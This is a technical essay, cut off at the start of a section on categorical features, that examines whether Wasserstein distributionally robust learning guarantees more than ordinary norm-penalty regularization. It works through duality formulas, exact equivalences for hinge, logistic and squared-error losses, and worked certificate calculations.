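# Whether Wasserstein distributionally robust learning guarantees more than ordinary regularization

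## What a Wasserstein-robust model promises, and what a regularized one promises

Wasserstein distributionally robust learning trains a statistical model to do well on every data distribution close to the training sample. Two distributions are close if one can be turned into the other by moving probability mass a short distance on average. The method comes from distributionally robust optimization. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) credit the start of this field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. The field lies between stochastic programming, which minimizes expected loss under one given distribution, and robust optimization, which drops probabilities and prepares for the worst outcome in some set. Preparing for the worst outcome can make decisions too cautious for practical use. Distributionally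 robust optimization keeps probabilities but treats the distribution as uncertain, and looks for the decision whose worst expected loss across a set of distributions is lowest.

Some machine learning researchers see Wasserstein distributionally robust learning as a defence against distribution shift, the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Others point out that it often produces the same model as regularization, an older technique that considers no distribution other than that of the training data.

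### Fitting, overfitting and penalties

A prediction problem has an input $x$ (such as a patient's measurements), an outcome or label $y$ (whether the patient recovers) and a model with adjustable coefficients $\beta$. A loss function $\ell_\beta(x,y)$ gives worse predictions higher scores. The modeller wants the lowest expected loss under the distribution that produces the data, but has only a sample of $n$ cases from it. Empirical risk minimization therefore picks the model with the lowest average loss on the sample.

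That lowest average is too optimistic, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) explains. For any model fixed in advance, the average loss on a sample equals the true loss on average across samples. But the minimum over models adapts to the accidents of each sample, so on average it falls below the lowest true loss that any model can achieve, and therefore below the true loss of the chosen model. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and statisticians call it overfitting.

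The usual remedy is a regularizer, or penalty, which discourages some models:

$$\min_\beta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_\beta(x_i,y_i)+\alpha\,J(\beta).$$

The term $J(\beta)$ is typically large for models with large coefficients or steep responses, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. In practice, modellers often choose $\alpha$ by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. On its face, the formula gives no guarantee about data from other distributions.

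### Transport cost and the Wasserstein ball

The robust method starts from an explicit set of alternatives to the training distribution, which gives each of the $n$ training cases probability $1/n$. The modeller chooses a transport cost for changing one case into another, per unit of probability moved. For numerical features, this is usually a distance. The transport cost must also cover changes to the label. For regression, *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) adds the change in the outcome to the distance between the inputs. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) makes the transport cost infinite for any change of label when only the features should move.

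A transport plan lists how much probability goes from where to where. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the total cost of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other, which is why computer scientists also call it the earth mover's distance. Type 1 averages the distances moved, and type 2 takes the root of the averaged squared distances:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\|z-z'\|,\qquad W_2(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\|z-z'\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

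Here $z=(x,y)$ is a case, $z'$ is its destination, and $\pi$ ranges over the plans that turn $P$ into $Q$. (Read "inf" as a minimum and "sup", below, as a maximum, with the proviso that no plan or distribution need quite reach it.) The Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ contains all distributions within distance $r$ of a central one, usually the training sample $\hat P_n$. Robust training then solves a minimax problem:

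$$\min_\beta\ \sup_{Q:\ W(Q,\hat P_n)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell_\beta(x,y)\big].$$

The inner part is the worst-case loss of the model $\beta$. We can think of the problem as a game in which the modeller first picks a model and an adversary then rearranges the data, within the radius $r$, to maximize that model's loss. When $r = 0$, the adversary cannot change the data, and the problem reduces to empirical risk minimization.

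The radius limits the average movement, and puts no limit on how far any one case may go. Three quite different rearrangements cost the same under type 1:

| Share of the probability moved | Distance moved | Type 1 cost | Type 2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Half | 0.2 | 0.1 | about 0.14 |
| One hundredth | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

Type 2 squares the distance, so long moves use more of the budget. With a type 2 budget of 0.1, the last hundredth of the probability could travel only a distance of 1. Under type 1, the adversary can keep moving a smaller share farther, without limit. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann note that it can send probability off to infinity on a finite budget if the share it moves shrinks as the distance grows.

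Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues count this as a merit, since the ball then includes "black swans", events unlike anything in the training sample. A ball built on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common alternative that compares the probabilities of the same events under two distributions, contains only reweighted versions of the cases already seen. But a Wasserstein ball can exclude a modest change that affects every case. If every case in deployment has moved by 0.2 in the same direction, the new distribution lies outside a ball of radius 0.1, although that ball includes distributions in which a few cases have moved by 10 or 100.

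### The worst case as a price

The inner problem ranges over infinitely many distributions, and it would be of little use without a simpler form. That form is a duality formula, which Gao and colleagues state for the ball around a sample, with $p$ equal to 1 or 2 for the two types of distance:

$$\sup_{Q:\ W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\beta(z)]=\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\lambda r^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_{z}\big[\ell_\beta(z)-\lambda\|z-z_i\|^p\big]\Big\}.$$

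We can replace the adversary's transport budget, $r^p$, with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of transport. The adversary then moves each case to wherever the loss minus the penalty is greatest, and can treat each case separately because the cases no longer share a budget. Adding $\lambda r^p$, the penalty for using the whole budget, gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss for any $\lambda \ge 0$, because no distribution in the ball uses more than the budget. The smallest of these bounds over all $\lambda$ equals the worst-case loss.

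Suppose a classifier gets all 100 training cases right, and each error would count as a loss of 1. Ten of the cases lie 0.5 from the boundary where the prediction changes, and ninety lie 2 from it. Labels stay fixed and the type 1 radius is 0.1, which limits the total of probability times distance moved. The adversary first moves the ten near cases to the boundary, which uses 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, half the budget. The other half is enough to move a further 0.025 of the probability across the distance of 2, since a case's probability can be split. The worst-case error rate is therefore 12.5 percent. The formula gives the same answer with a penalty of 0.5 per unit of distance. The budget term is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, the near cases add 0.1 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.075, and the distant cases add nothing because the penalty cancels the whole gain. A penalty of 1 would give 15 percent, a valid but looser bound.

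This calculation does not depend on how the classifier was trained. A certificate is a proved upper bound on a given model's expected loss for every distribution in a stated set. Anyone who can solve the inner problem can compute one for a model trained by plain empirical risk minimization or with a penalty. Robust training adds a search for the model with the lowest worst-case loss at the chosen radius. The comparison with regularization therefore depends on how much lower that loss is and whether the difference matters in practice.

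There is also a shortcut that needs no inner problem. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest rate at which its value can change per unit of distance in its input. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$, then at a price of $L$ no move pays for itself. Kuhn and colleagues, in the 2019 tutorial, accordingly show that the worst-case loss is at most

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_\beta(x_i,y_i)+r\,L.$$

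This has the form of an ordinary regularized objective, with steepness as the penalty and the radius as its strength. A modeller who minimizes it gets a certificate for the whole ball without setting up the game. The same model has a certificate at every other radius, found by putting the new $r$ into the formula. If the loss jumps, as the count of errors in the example does, its Lipschitz constant is infinite and the bound is uninformative.

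For a linear prediction, steepness is the size of the coefficients, measured by the dual norm of the chosen distance. The dual norm gives the largest change in the prediction per unit moved. Take two features with coefficients 3 and 4. If distance is straight-line distance, the dual norm is 5. If distance is the sum of the changes in the two features, the prediction changes most when only the second feature moves, and the dual norm is 4. If distance is the larger of the two changes, both features can move a full unit, and the dual norm is 7. For many linear models, Gao and colleagues prove that the shortcut is exact, so the robust objective is a penalized one.

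### Changes in the inputs and changes in the rule

Whether a ball covers the shifts that matter depends on the kind of shift as well as its size. In a covariate shift, or X-shift, the frequency of different inputs changes, but the relation of outcome to input stays the same. For example, a hospital may admit more old patients, while patients of a given age and condition recover as often as before. In a conditional shift, or Y|X-shift, that relation changes. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) traces such shifts in tabular data to unrecorded variables. Patients in two regions may have identical records but differ in diet, exercise or smoking, and so in their rate of disease. Under a conditional shift, a model may have to do worse in one place to do well in another.

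The transport cost does not separate covariate shifts from conditional shifts. Suppose that 30 percent of patients in the sample recover and that the modeller makes the cost of changing a label infinite. Then exactly 30 percent recover in every distribution in the ball, whatever its radius. A hospital with the same patients but a recovery rate of 40 percent is infinitely far away. So is a hospital with a pure covariate shift, if its older patients bring the overall rate down to 25 percent. But the ball does contain some conditional shifts, because the adversary can move a recovered patient's measurements to values that usually go with a bad outcome and keep the label. A finite label cost lets the recovery rate vary, but then the modeller has to decide how large a change in blood pressure is equivalent to changing a label.

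### Three claims that are easy to run together

Papers on the method make three different claims for it, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

**(a) A valid bound on loss for same-source data.** Same-source data are test data drawn independently from the distribution that produced the training data. In *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) seek a number that is at least as large as the true expected loss of the chosen decision, with a stated probability over the draw of the sample. They call this number a certificate, using the word more narrowly than we did above. The worst-case loss over the ball is such a number if the radius is large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with that probability. A Kullback-Leibler ball around a finite sample never contains a continuous true distribution,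 so it cannot give a bound in this way when the true distribution is continuous.

This claim does not involve distribution shift. The ball has to cover only the gap between a sample and the distribution it came from, so the theory lets the radius shrink to zero as the sample grows. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude that most such results support using the method against overfitting, not against shifts of any real size. Ordinary training also has a guarantee when there is no shift. The bound that Li and colleagues give for empirical risk minimization then leaves only a sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. That bound limits how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one, whereas Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's limits the loss itself.

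**(b) The bound is valid for every distribution in the ball.** This is true by construction wherever the worst-case loss or an upper bound on it can be computed. Sinha and colleagues offer such a bound for neural networks, for what they call "small to moderate" amounts of robustness. But the deployment distribution may lie outside the ball. If the ball is centered on the sample, a radius that is sure to cover the deployment distribution must allow for both the sampling gap and the shift, and the training data are informative only about the sampling gap.

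**(c) The model performs better** than the alternative on the data it is deployed on. Neither of the other two claims implies this. The deployment distribution is rarely the worst one in the ball, and a model that sacrifices some accuracy to protect against the worst one may perform worse on all the others.

Li and colleagues address this third claim by bounding how far a model's loss in deployment exceeds the best loss attainable there. For empirical risk minimization, the shift adds at most $L$ times the Wasserstein distance from source to deployment, where $L$ now covers every model under consideration. For the robust model, $L$ multiplies only the part of that distance beyond the ball's radius, but the bound also includes the amount by which the worst case in the ball raises the loss of the source's best model. The robust bound is lower only if that amount is less than $L$ times the radius.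 Even then, the robust model may not have the lower loss, because both bounds are only upper limits.

Their own example shows how little the robust method can change. The decision is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, the loss is $|1-xz|$, and $z$ always equals 1 in the source data. Empirical risk minimization picks $x=1$, and so does the robust method for every radius below 1. Now suppose the radius is 0.5 and $z$ is 1.5 in deployment. The deployment distribution lies in the ball, and the certificate of 0.5 is correct for both methods because both have a loss of exactly 0.5, while $x=2/3$ would have had zero loss.

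We check each of the eight cases below against all three claims and ask whether a regularized model would have had the same guarantee.

### Who holds what

The case for the method comes mainly from operations research and mathematical statistics. In their 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues argue that ordinary data-driven decisions promise more than they deliver, while robust ones "under-promise and over-deliver" whenever the ball contains the true distribution. They add that the robust problem is often no harder to solve than a standard convex program. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal Generalization Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, present the method as capturing both uncertainty in the data and distribution shifts, and point to guarantees that avoid the curse of dimensionality, the very rapid growth in the data needed as the number of features increases. Advocates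 know about the link to penalties and count it in the method's favour, because it explains why penalties work and because Gao and colleagues use it to derive new ones for models that had no obvious candidate.

Critics start from the same link. If the robust and penalized models are the same, they have the same certificate, and the robust derivation explains the guarantee without adding to it. Where the models differ, critics object to the choice of ball. Liu and colleagues complain that these methods optimize over a postulated set of shifts while few researchers check what real shifts look like. In the tabular data they examined, real shifts were mostly in the conditional distribution. Enlarging the ball does not easily solve this, because preparing for an adversary can lead to overly conservative solutions, as Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025) note in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret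 Optimization*. They propose minimizing regret, the shortfall from the best decision available, instead of the worst-case loss.

These positions concern particular claims, and some researchers have contributed to both sides. Jose Blanchet worked on the equivalence between robust objectives and penalties for linear regression before writing about conservatism. Hongseok Namkoong co-wrote the paper by Sinha and colleagues, a leading source of certificates for neural networks, and the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, a leading source of doubts about robust methods under real distribution shifts.

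## Linear models with numerical features: the robust objective is a norm penalty

A linear classifier gives a case with features $x$ the score $\beta^\top x$ and predicts its label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, from the sign of the score. The margin $m=y\,\beta^\top x$ is positive when the prediction is right, and its absolute value grows with the case's distance from the boundary. Two common losses depend only on the margin. Hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is $\max(0,1-m)$, so it is zero for margins of at least 1 and rises by 1 for each unit the margin falls below 1. Logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-m})$, is a smooth curve with a similar shape. Neither loss changes by more than 1 per unit of margin, so both have a Lipschitz constant $L=1$ as functions of the margin.

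Suppose that the features are numbers without upper or lower limits, that labels cannot change, and that the ball is of type 1 with radius $r$. Then, for every choice of coefficients,

$$\sup_{Q:\ W_1(Q,\hat P_n)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\beta(x,y)]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_\beta(x_i,y_i)+r\,L\,\|\beta\|_*,$$

where $\|\beta\|_*$ is the dual norm of the coefficients. The left side is the robust objective and the right side is an ordinary penalized one, so the two methods choose the same model.

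### Why the two objectives are equal

Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, prove the equality without using the duality formula. They show that no distribution in the ball gives a value above the right-hand side, and that some give values arbitrarily close to it.

For the upper bound, move one case from $x$ to $x'$ and keep its label. By the definition of the dual norm, the margin changes by at most $\|\beta\|_*\|x'-x\|$, and the loss by at most $L$ times that. Now take any distribution $Q$ in the ball and the cheapest transport plan $\pi$ from the sample to $Q$. The average distance moved under this plan is at most $r$, and therefore

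$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_\beta]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\ell_\beta]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell_\beta(x',y)-\ell_\beta(x,y)\big]\le L\|\beta\|_*\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\|x'-x\|\le r\,L\,\|\beta\|_*.$$

For the lower bound, the adversary picks a distance $d$ larger than $r$. At each training case, it leaves a share $1-r/d$ of the probability in place and moves the remaining $r/d$ a distance $d$ in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. The average distance moved is $(r/d)\times d=r$, the most allowed, and the margin of the part that moves falls by $d\|\beta\|_*$.

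Under hinge loss, if a case starts at a margin of 1 or less, the loss on the part that moves rises by exactly $d\|\beta\|_*$. That part is a share $r/d$ of the case, so the case's average loss rises by $r\|\beta\|_*$, whatever the distance $d$. A case that starts at a margin $m$ above 1 must first cross the flat part of the loss, so its average loss rises by $r\|\beta\|_*-r(m-1)/d$ once $d$ is large enough. The shortfall, $r(m-1)/d$, vanishes as $d$ grows. Under logistic loss the shortfall is at most $r\log(1+e^m)/d$, which also vanishes. The lower bound therefore matches the upper bound, and the formula is exact.

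Gao and colleagues had derived the same formula through duality in 2017. As printed, their theorem requires the slope of the loss to approach $L$ at both ends of the line, which excludes hinge loss because it is flat at one end. Hinge loss does meet the condition that Chu and colleagues use. For each training case, there must be a point at least $r$ away such that the loss rises between the two at an average rate as close to the maximum as one likes.

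### What the worst case looks like

With a radius of 0.1 and $d=100$, the adversary moves 0.1 percent of the probability 100 units to the wrong side and leaves the rest where it was. With $d=10{,}000$, it moves only one part in 100,000. A type 1 budget permits probability to escape to infinity in this way. As $d$ grows without bound, the fraction moved shrinks to zero, but in the limit the expected loss is still higher by $r\|\beta\|_*$.

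With logistic loss, the adversary needs the escape to approach the bound, because the slope is below 1 everywhere and approaches 1 only far out. With hinge loss, the escape is often unnecessary. If at least one of the $n$ training cases has a margin of 1 or less, the adversary can reach the bound exactly by using the whole budget to move all of that case's probability a distance $nr$. If every case has such a margin, moving all of them by $r$ also reaches the bound. A small shift in every record can therefore increase the loss as much as an extreme change to one record, and the certificate does not distinguish between them.

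Real features have limits, and Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2022) object in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* that earlier equivalence results for type 1 balls assume unbounded data. For a wider class of problems, they prove a looser relation in which, with high probability, the robust loss lies between two penalized objectives, one whose penalty weight is the full radius and one whose weight is some fraction of it. For hinge loss and a small radius, the limits may not matter. At a radius of 0.1, the formula stays exact if one case in thirty has a margin of at most 1 and room to move 3 units in the wrong direction. For logistic loss, the true worst case is somewhat below the formula whenever the features are limited.

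### A certificate in numbers

Suppose a classifier has an average hinge loss of 0.20 on the training data and a coefficient norm of 2. Its worst-case loss is 0.20 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.40 at a radius of 0.1, and 1.20 at a radius of 0.5.

These certificates bound the expected hinge loss, which is at least as large as the error rate. This is because a misclassified case has a margin of zero or less, and so a hinge loss of at least 1. The first certificate limits the error rate to 40 percent anywhere in the ball. The second limits it to 120 percent, which every classifier satisfies. For this model, the bound on the error rate reaches 100 percent, and so becomes uninformative, at a radius of 0.4. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, a deployment population that differs only in having one feature 0.4 higher for everyone is already at that distance.

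Even the 40 percent figure may be far from the true worst error rate. An adversary who moves 0.1 percent of the probability 100 units away can add 0.20 to the hinge loss, but adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. Finding the worst error rate requires a separate calculation, like the one for the 100 training cases above.

A model with all coefficients at zero has a margin of zero on every case, so its hinge loss is exactly 1 under every distribution. At a radius of 0.5, it therefore does better on the robust objective than the classifier, whose certificate is 1.20. Ordinary regularization has the same effect when the penalty is too strong, because the two objectives are mathematically equivalent here.

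### Squared error and the square-root lasso

The link between robustness and penalties is older than its Wasserstein form. Gao and colleagues, in their 2022 paper, trace it to work by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor published by 2009, on robust optimization with data. That work recovered the penalties of support vector machines and of the lasso, a form of least squares that penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and co-authors proved a Wasserstein version for logistic regression in 2015. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy followed in 2019 with results for support vector machines and linear regression, among them one for the square-root lasso:

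$$\min_\beta\ \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\beta^\top x_i)^2}\;+\;r\,\|\beta\|_1.$$

The first term is the root mean squared error on the training data, and $\|\beta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. Statisticians had introduced this estimator because its best penalty weight does not depend on how noisy the outcomes are, a reason unrelated to distribution shift.

A type 1 ball is useless for squared error. If the adversary sends a share $r/d$ of the probability a distance $d$, the squared error on that share grows like $d^2\|\beta\|_*^2$, and the average grows like $r\,d\,\|\beta\|_*^2$, without limit. Under a type 2 budget the share can be only $r^2/d^2$, which keeps the average finite. When the features can move and the outcomes cannot, the result is

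$$\sup_{Q:\ W_2(Q,\hat P_n)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(y-\beta^\top x)^2\big]=\left(\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(y_i-\beta^\top x_i)^2}+r\,\|\beta\|_*\right)^2.$$

The proof again establishes an upper bound and then shows that the adversary can reach it. Moving a case by $d$ changes its prediction error by at most $d\|\beta\|_*$, so by the triangle inequality the root mean squared error rises by at most $r\|\beta\|_*$. To reach this bound, the adversary moves each case in proportion to the model's existing error on it, in the direction that increases that error. All the model's errors on the training data then grow by the same factor, and no case has to move arbitrarily far.

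If the distance between two cases is the largest difference in any one feature, the dual norm is $\|\beta\|_1$. The robust model is then the square-root lasso, because squaring the whole expression does not change which coefficients minimize it. For a model with coefficients 3 and 4, a root mean squared error of 1 and a radius of 0.1, the worst-case mean squared error is (1 + 0.1 × 7)² = 2.89. With straight-line distance, the dual norm is 5 and the worst case is 2.25.

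The ordinary lasso, which penalizes the mean squared error itself, gives the same models as the square-root lasso, but with different penalty weights. A lasso solution with weight $\alpha$ and a nonzero training error is also the square-root lasso solution with weight $\alpha$ divided by twice its root mean squared error. Lasso users have therefore been solving Wasserstein robust problems without calculating the radius.

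When the adversary can also change the outcome, the penalty sometimes has no effect. For absolute error and a type 1 ball, where the distance between two data points is the distance between their features plus the difference in their outcomes, Gao and colleagues find a penalty of $r\max(\|\beta\|_*,1)$. The penalty is $r$ for every model with $\|\beta\|_*<1$, because the adversary increases the loss more by changing outcomes than by changing features. If empirical risk minimization already picks such a model, robust training does too.

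### A larger ball for the same penalty

The ball in these results is not the only one that yields the penalty. Montiel Olea, Rush and colleagues (2022), in *The Out-of-Sample Prediction Error of the √LASSO and Related Estimators*, build one around prediction errors. Take any coefficients $\gamma$ and compute the errors $y-\gamma^\top x$ under two distributions $P$ and $Q$. That gives two distributions of single numbers, and the Wasserstein distance between them is easy to find. Divide it by $1+\|\gamma\|_1$, since large coefficients magnify any difference, and take the largest result over all $\gamma$:

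$$\widehat W(P,Q)=\sup_{\gamma}\ \frac{W_2\big(y-\gamma^\top x\ \text{under}\ P,\ \ y-\gamma^\top x\ \text{under}\ Q\big)}{1+\|\gamma\|_1}.$$

This is a max-sliced Wasserstein distance. Each $\gamma$ gives a one-dimensional slice of the data, and the distance between two distributions is their Wasserstein distance on the slice where they differ most. Two distributions are close if every linear predictor makes similar errors on both, even if they differ in other ways.

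The worst-case root mean squared error over a max-sliced ball of radius $r$ is the training value plus $r(1+\|\beta\|_1)$. The extra $r$ is the same for all models, so the minimizer is again the square-root lasso. An ordinary type 2 ball has exactly the same worst case when features and outcomes can both move and the distance is the largest single change. But Montiel Olea and colleagues show that the max-sliced ball contains that ordinary ball, so the same penalty and certificate cover more distributions than the ordinary analysis shows. The covered distributions include some conditional shifts. For example, if every outcome rises by 0.1 and the features do not change, the new distribution is at a distance of 0.1 from the training distribution.

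To set the penalty weight, Montiel Olea and colleagues choose a radius $r_n$ large enough that the ball around the sample contains the source distribution with probability $1-\alpha$. For squared error, $r_n$ shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so sixteen times as much data roughly halves it. They assume independent draws from the source and a finite moment of order above 4. They do not assume that most of the true coefficients are zero, as work on the lasso often does. The exact formula for $r_n$ involves an unknown moment of the data, but rescaling the features leaves only a moment of the outcome unknown, which is usually easy to estimate.

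The bound then covers every test distribution $Q$ within a max-sliced distance $\varepsilon$ of the source. With probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the draw of the sample, it holds for all coefficients at once:

$$\text{RMSE}_Q(\beta)\ \le\ \text{RMSE}_{\text{train}}(\beta)+(r_n+\varepsilon)\,(1+\|\beta\|_1).$$

Suppose that $r_n$ is 0.05 and the model with coefficients 3 and 4 has a training root mean squared error (RMSE) of 1. The bound on its RMSE is then 1.4 on data from the same source, and 2.2 if the deployment distribution may be 0.1 away ($\varepsilon = 0.1$). The sample size and the moments determine $r_n$, but the training data don't determine $\varepsilon$.

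The theory offers little evidence that the penalized model performs better than other linear predictors. For any alternative, Montiel Olea and colleagues can construct a distribution in the ball on which the penalized model does at least as well. But that distribution is the alternative's worst case, and the alternative may perform better on every other distribution in the ball.

### How far the equality extends

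The equality holds only if the adversary can increase the loss at the full rate over its whole budget. If the loss is bounded, this fails once the radius is large enough. Chu and colleagues give the example of a loss that rises linearly from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, with a single training case halfway up. The formula is exact up to a radius of $1/\|\beta\|_*$. Beyond that, the worst-case loss stays at 1 while the penalized objective keeps rising.

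Hinge loss with a type 2 ball is a more practical exception. Suppose the earlier classifier, with a training loss of 0.20 and a norm of 2, has margins of 1 or less on a quarter of the cases and at least 1.2 on the rest. With a type 2 radius of 0.1, the best attack moves each case in that quarter by 0.2 and leaves the rest unchanged. This adds 0.25 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.10, for a worst-case loss of 0.30, compared with 0.40 under the norm penalty. Moving a tiny share of the probability far away is no longer an effective attack, so cases on the flat part of the loss don't add to the exact penalty, which depends on how many cases are on the sloped part.

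Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show how general this exception is. For balls of any type above 1 and convex losses, a plain norm penalty is exact at every radius and around every central distribution only if the loss is linear or an absolute value, so that its slope has the same size everywhere. If the loss is instead a function raised to a power equal to the ball's type, as squared error is for type 2, the penalty can be exact in the square-root lasso's form, with the norm added to the root of the average loss. This works when the function being raised has one of four shapes: a hinge rising to the right, a hinge rising to the left, an absolute value with or without a flat zone in the middle, or an absolute value plus a positive constant. Wu and colleagues prove that no other nonnegative, convex and Lipschitz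 function works.

Huang, Li and Mao (2025), in *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly*, go beyond linear scores and average losses to study when the worst case over a ball in many dimensions equals the worst case over a ball around the one-dimensional distribution of the losses. Equality for every risk measure that never falls when losses rise requires that, from every point and for every length, some move of that length raises the loss by a fixed rate times the length. The convex losses that qualify are maxima of linear pieces whose coefficient vectors all have the same dual norm. Absolute error qualifies, but hinge loss does not because one of its two pieces is flat. For balls of type above 1, the same condition determines which convex losses have an exact penalty for a broad family of risk measures that includes the average.

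Allowing labels to change also breaks the equality, as Gao and colleagues note. Flipping the label of a case with a margin of 5 raises its hinge loss from 0 to 6 and counts as a fixed distance. If that distance is small, the flip adds more loss per unit of distance than any movement of the features. The exact penalty would then have to depend on the scores as well as the coefficients. Categorical features, which cannot move by small amounts or without limit, are another exception and the subject of the next section. As long as the labels are fixed and the features are numerical, though, the first half of the proof still holds, so the penalized objective remains a valid certificate but is too pessimistic.

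### What the regularized model inherits

Where the equality holds, a modeller who adds $r\|\beta\|_*$ to the hinge loss as ordinary regularization gets the robust model for radius $r$, along with its certificate. The squared norm that support vector machines usually penalize also gives a robust model. If a solution with penalty $\alpha\|\beta\|^2$ has norm $s$, the same coefficients minimize the objective with penalty $2\alpha s\|\beta\|$. A support vector machine trained with $\alpha=0.05$ whose coefficients have norm 2 is therefore the robust model for radius 0.2.

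A model trained without a penalty has a certificate too, as the previous section explained. Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, state the Lipschitz bound behind it for any function of the data: between two distributions, its average changes by at most its Lipschitz constant times the transport distance. They use it to prove a theorem about plain empirical risk minimization under shift. Suppose there are $K$ possible decisions, $N$ training cases and losses no larger than $M$ in size, that $L$ is a Lipschitz constant valid for all the decisions, and that the deployment distribution is within a type 2 distance $r$ of the source. Then, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the loss of the chosen decision in deployment exceeds the lowest possible loss there by at most

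$$2M\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2K/\alpha)}{N}}+2Lr.$$

The last term has a factor of 2 because the shift can make the chosen decision worse and some rejected decision better. With 1,000 decisions, 10,000 cases, $M=L=1$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $r=0.1$, the first term, which is the only one that more data reduces, is about 0.09, and the last is 0.2.

The theorem is limited to a finite set of decisions that share one Lipschitz constant, but linear models with unrestricted coefficients have no such constant, so a penalty can help. Suppose an unpenalized classifier has a training hinge loss of 0.05 and a coefficient norm of 10, while a penalized one has a loss of 0.20 and a norm of 2. At a radius of 0.1, their certificates are 1.05 and 0.40. Below a radius of about 0.019, the unpenalized model has the better certificate. Both models have a guarantee, but the penalty can make it much stronger at the radii that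 matter.

Experiments that compare robust training only with empirical risk minimization cannot separate these effects. Villuendas and colleagues routed traffic through a network of 24 nodes and 76 links based on the city of Sioux Falls. On shifted scenarios, the average objective, which reflects total travel time, was 1.04 million for the robust solution and 1.92 million for empirical risk minimization. However, they made the training scenarios optimistic and the test scenarios pessimistic, which favours caution, and they did not test a penalized alternative. In their second problem, the planner picks links that connect all points of a network, at costs that depend on pairs of links. If those costs can take any value, the exact robust objective is the average training cost plus a ridge penalty, equal to the radius times the sum of squares of the decision variables. This objective beat empirical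 risk minimization on shifted data in the three instances they show, but that result supports ridge regularization as much as robustness.

It is unremarkable for a penalty to have a robust interpretation, because the modeller can choose the transport cost. For least squares with a ridge penalty, Chu and colleagues find a matching ball in which the cost of moving a case from $z$ to $z'$ is $\|z'-z\|\,\|z'+z\|$. This cost is zero when every feature and the outcome change sign together, which is not a plausible description of how hospitals or markets differ. The equality still holds, but it supports a claim of robustness to real shifts only if the transport cost plausibly describes those shifts.

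### The radius that cross-validation picks

Most modellers choose the penalty weight by cross-validation, comparing several weights on held-out data and repeating this with different parts of the sample held out. Because the robust objective equals the penalized one, the weight they choose is also a radius, and cross-validation may seem to have measured how much shift to prepare for.

But the held-out cases come from the same source as the training data. A larger weight improves predictions on them only by reducing overfitting, which depends mostly on the sample size, the noise and the number of features. Suppose cross-validation picks a weight of 0.1 with 500 patients and 0.01 with 50,000. The second model is based on a far better estimate of the source distribution, but its ball is ten times smaller, and the hospital that will use it differs from the source as much as before. Or suppose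 the model will be used at two hospitals, one at a distance of 0.02 from the source and one at 0.3. Cross-validation gives the same radius for both because the training data are the same. Robust models with a cross-validated radius have this defect too, since they are the same models as the regularized ones.

After training, the modeller can still put any other radius into the formula. For the classifier with a training loss of 0.20 and a norm of 2, a radius of 0.3 gives a certificate of 0.80. A different model may have a lower worst-case loss at that radius, but finding it requires retraining with a weight of 0.3. Either way, the value 0.3 has to come from outside the training data.

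The robust interpretation is useful in practice because it gives the penalty weight a unit. If an engineer knows that each sensor may drift by up to 0.05, the appropriate distance is the largest change in any feature. The penalty is then the sum of the absolute coefficients, and its weight is 0.05 plus an allowance for sampling error. Someone who sees the penalty only as a way to reduce overfitting has no reason to choose that norm or weight.

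Even then, the certificate will be conservative. Suppose the same classifier's norm of 2 is now the sum of its absolute coefficients, and a quarter of the cases again have margins of 1 or less while the rest have margins of at least 1.2. Without the sampling allowance, the certificate is 0.20 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30. A drift of at most 0.05 in each sensor lowers each margin by at most 0.1, so it can add at most 0.025 to the average loss. The remaining 0.075 of the penalty protects against a few cases moving much farther than any sensor drifts.

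## Logistic regression with categorical features: where the equivalence fails

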